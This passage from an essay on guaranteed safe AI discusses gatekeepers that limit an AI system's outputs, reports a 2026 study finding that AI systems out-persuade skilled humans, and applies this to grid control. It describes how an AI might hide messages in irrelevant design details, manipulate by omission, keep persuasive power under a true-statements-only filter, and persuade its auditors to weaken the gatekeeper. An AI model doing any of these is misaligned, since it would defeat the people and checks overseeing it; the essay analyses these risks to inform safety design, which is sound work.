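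An AI system might also communicate without any list, by hiding messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design. A defender of Dalrymple's plan acknowledged this risk but expected training to reduce it to an acceptable level by penalising complicated designs and biased choices among equally complicated ones. A critic replied that a system could manipulate people by leaving information out, and doubted that penalising any one simple property would make a system safe. The critic also thought that if an AI system can help in ways nobody has considered, it can probably do harm in such ways too. A drawback of a fixed list is that it can't include good advice nobody has thought of.

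### How persuasive AI systems are

The clerk example allows for an AI system that can talk people into anything. Nobody has shown that such a system is possible, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems already persuade better than skilled people do. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

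In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The researchers told the persuading AI systems to rely on information, and offered the skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters also chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

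| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI systems in their own experiment. By this measure, AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was clearly above the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking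 to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had chosen to take part in paid studies and were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than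 the persuaders they recruited.

A gatekeeper can't use these averages as bounds. Even if the average shift is 13 points, a few people could still do something drastic after the right message. The experiments also didn't test whether AI could persuade anyone to harm themselves or others. The newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and more capable models may be more persuasive.

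### Slower and shorter messages

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a crude limit on the channel. Without it, the AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly. In one condition, the researchers held them to the debaters' pace of about 55 words per message, with a delay of about 92 seconds. The AI systems then did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut message length by more than 80% but reduced the persuasive effect by only about 30%.

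Those shorter messages still carried far more information than the budgets above allow. At 11 bits a word, 55 words can carry 605 bits, and a typical conversation had about six such messages. The experiment doesn't show how persuasive an AI system would be with only 10 or 20 bits.

The limit probably worked by reducing the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. A gatekeeper that allowed only true statements might therefore leave much of an AI system's persuasive power intact, and the system could still choose which true statements to make.

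Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system might use persuasion on the people who audit it. In guaranteed safe AI, people decide what goes in the specification and whether to trust the world model. An AI system that can influence them can weaken the gatekeeper without sending it a forbidden output.

### Work that doesn't depend on individuals

Ammann excludes chatbots because natural language seems too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also calls the method less suitable for problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate.

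Electrical grids, which Ammann recommends, are an example of that exception. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and act independently. Their total use averages 1,000,000 kilowatts, with a standard deviation of only 1,000 kilowatts, or 0.1% of the total. The grid's model therefore doesn't need to explain why any particular household uses electricity when it does.

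But this works only while the households act independently. If the AI system that runs the grid can also message customers, a single message might persuade 5% of them to switch on a 3-kilowatt heater at the same moment. That would add 150,000 kilowatts, or 150 standard deviations. A sudden cut in electricity prices might have a similar effect. The designers therefore have to limit the system's messages and prices, or make sure the grid can cope with the households' combined response.

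Ammann also recommends supply chains, which may allow similar averaging over many customers, and research and development, which is harder because much of its output is documents for people to read. An AI system could run a laboratory's equipment within proven limits, but its report on the results would exceed a 30-bit budget within the first few words.

The commenter who raised the problem of psychology also asked how much valuable work the method would cover, and suspected it would limit such AI systems to tasks where people can prove that an answer is correct and unique. Ammann's essay argues that many narrow applications together could have a wide reach. The defender who discussed hidden messages similarly argued that world-changing economic growth doesn't require giving people direct access to general-purpose systems. That may be true, but hundreds of millions of people already talk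 to general-purpose chatbots every week, and a gatekeeper limited to narrow applications would not check those conversations.
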